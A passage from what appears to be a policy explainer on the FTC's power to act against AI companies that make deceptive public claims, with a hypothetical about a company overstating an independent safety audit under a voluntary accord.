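**Enforcing public promises.** The FTC can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The firm expected the investigation to compel testimony from executives and the production of documents.

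The agency has limited its AI enforcement in other respects. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier settlement with Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake product reviews. It still pursues false claims about what AI products can do, as Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains.

A company that signed the accord could face FTC action if it exaggerated its audit. Suppose it told business customers that an independent auditor had confirmed the safety of its models, when the auditor had examined one model and found serious faults. The claim would be false and could easily influence a purchase. The FTC would find it much harder to act against a company that missed its January board meeting, because the company promised only to "aim" for one and few customers would have chosen a chatbot because of that promise. The FTC could also do little about a developer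 that never signed the accord and never claimed to have an auditor.
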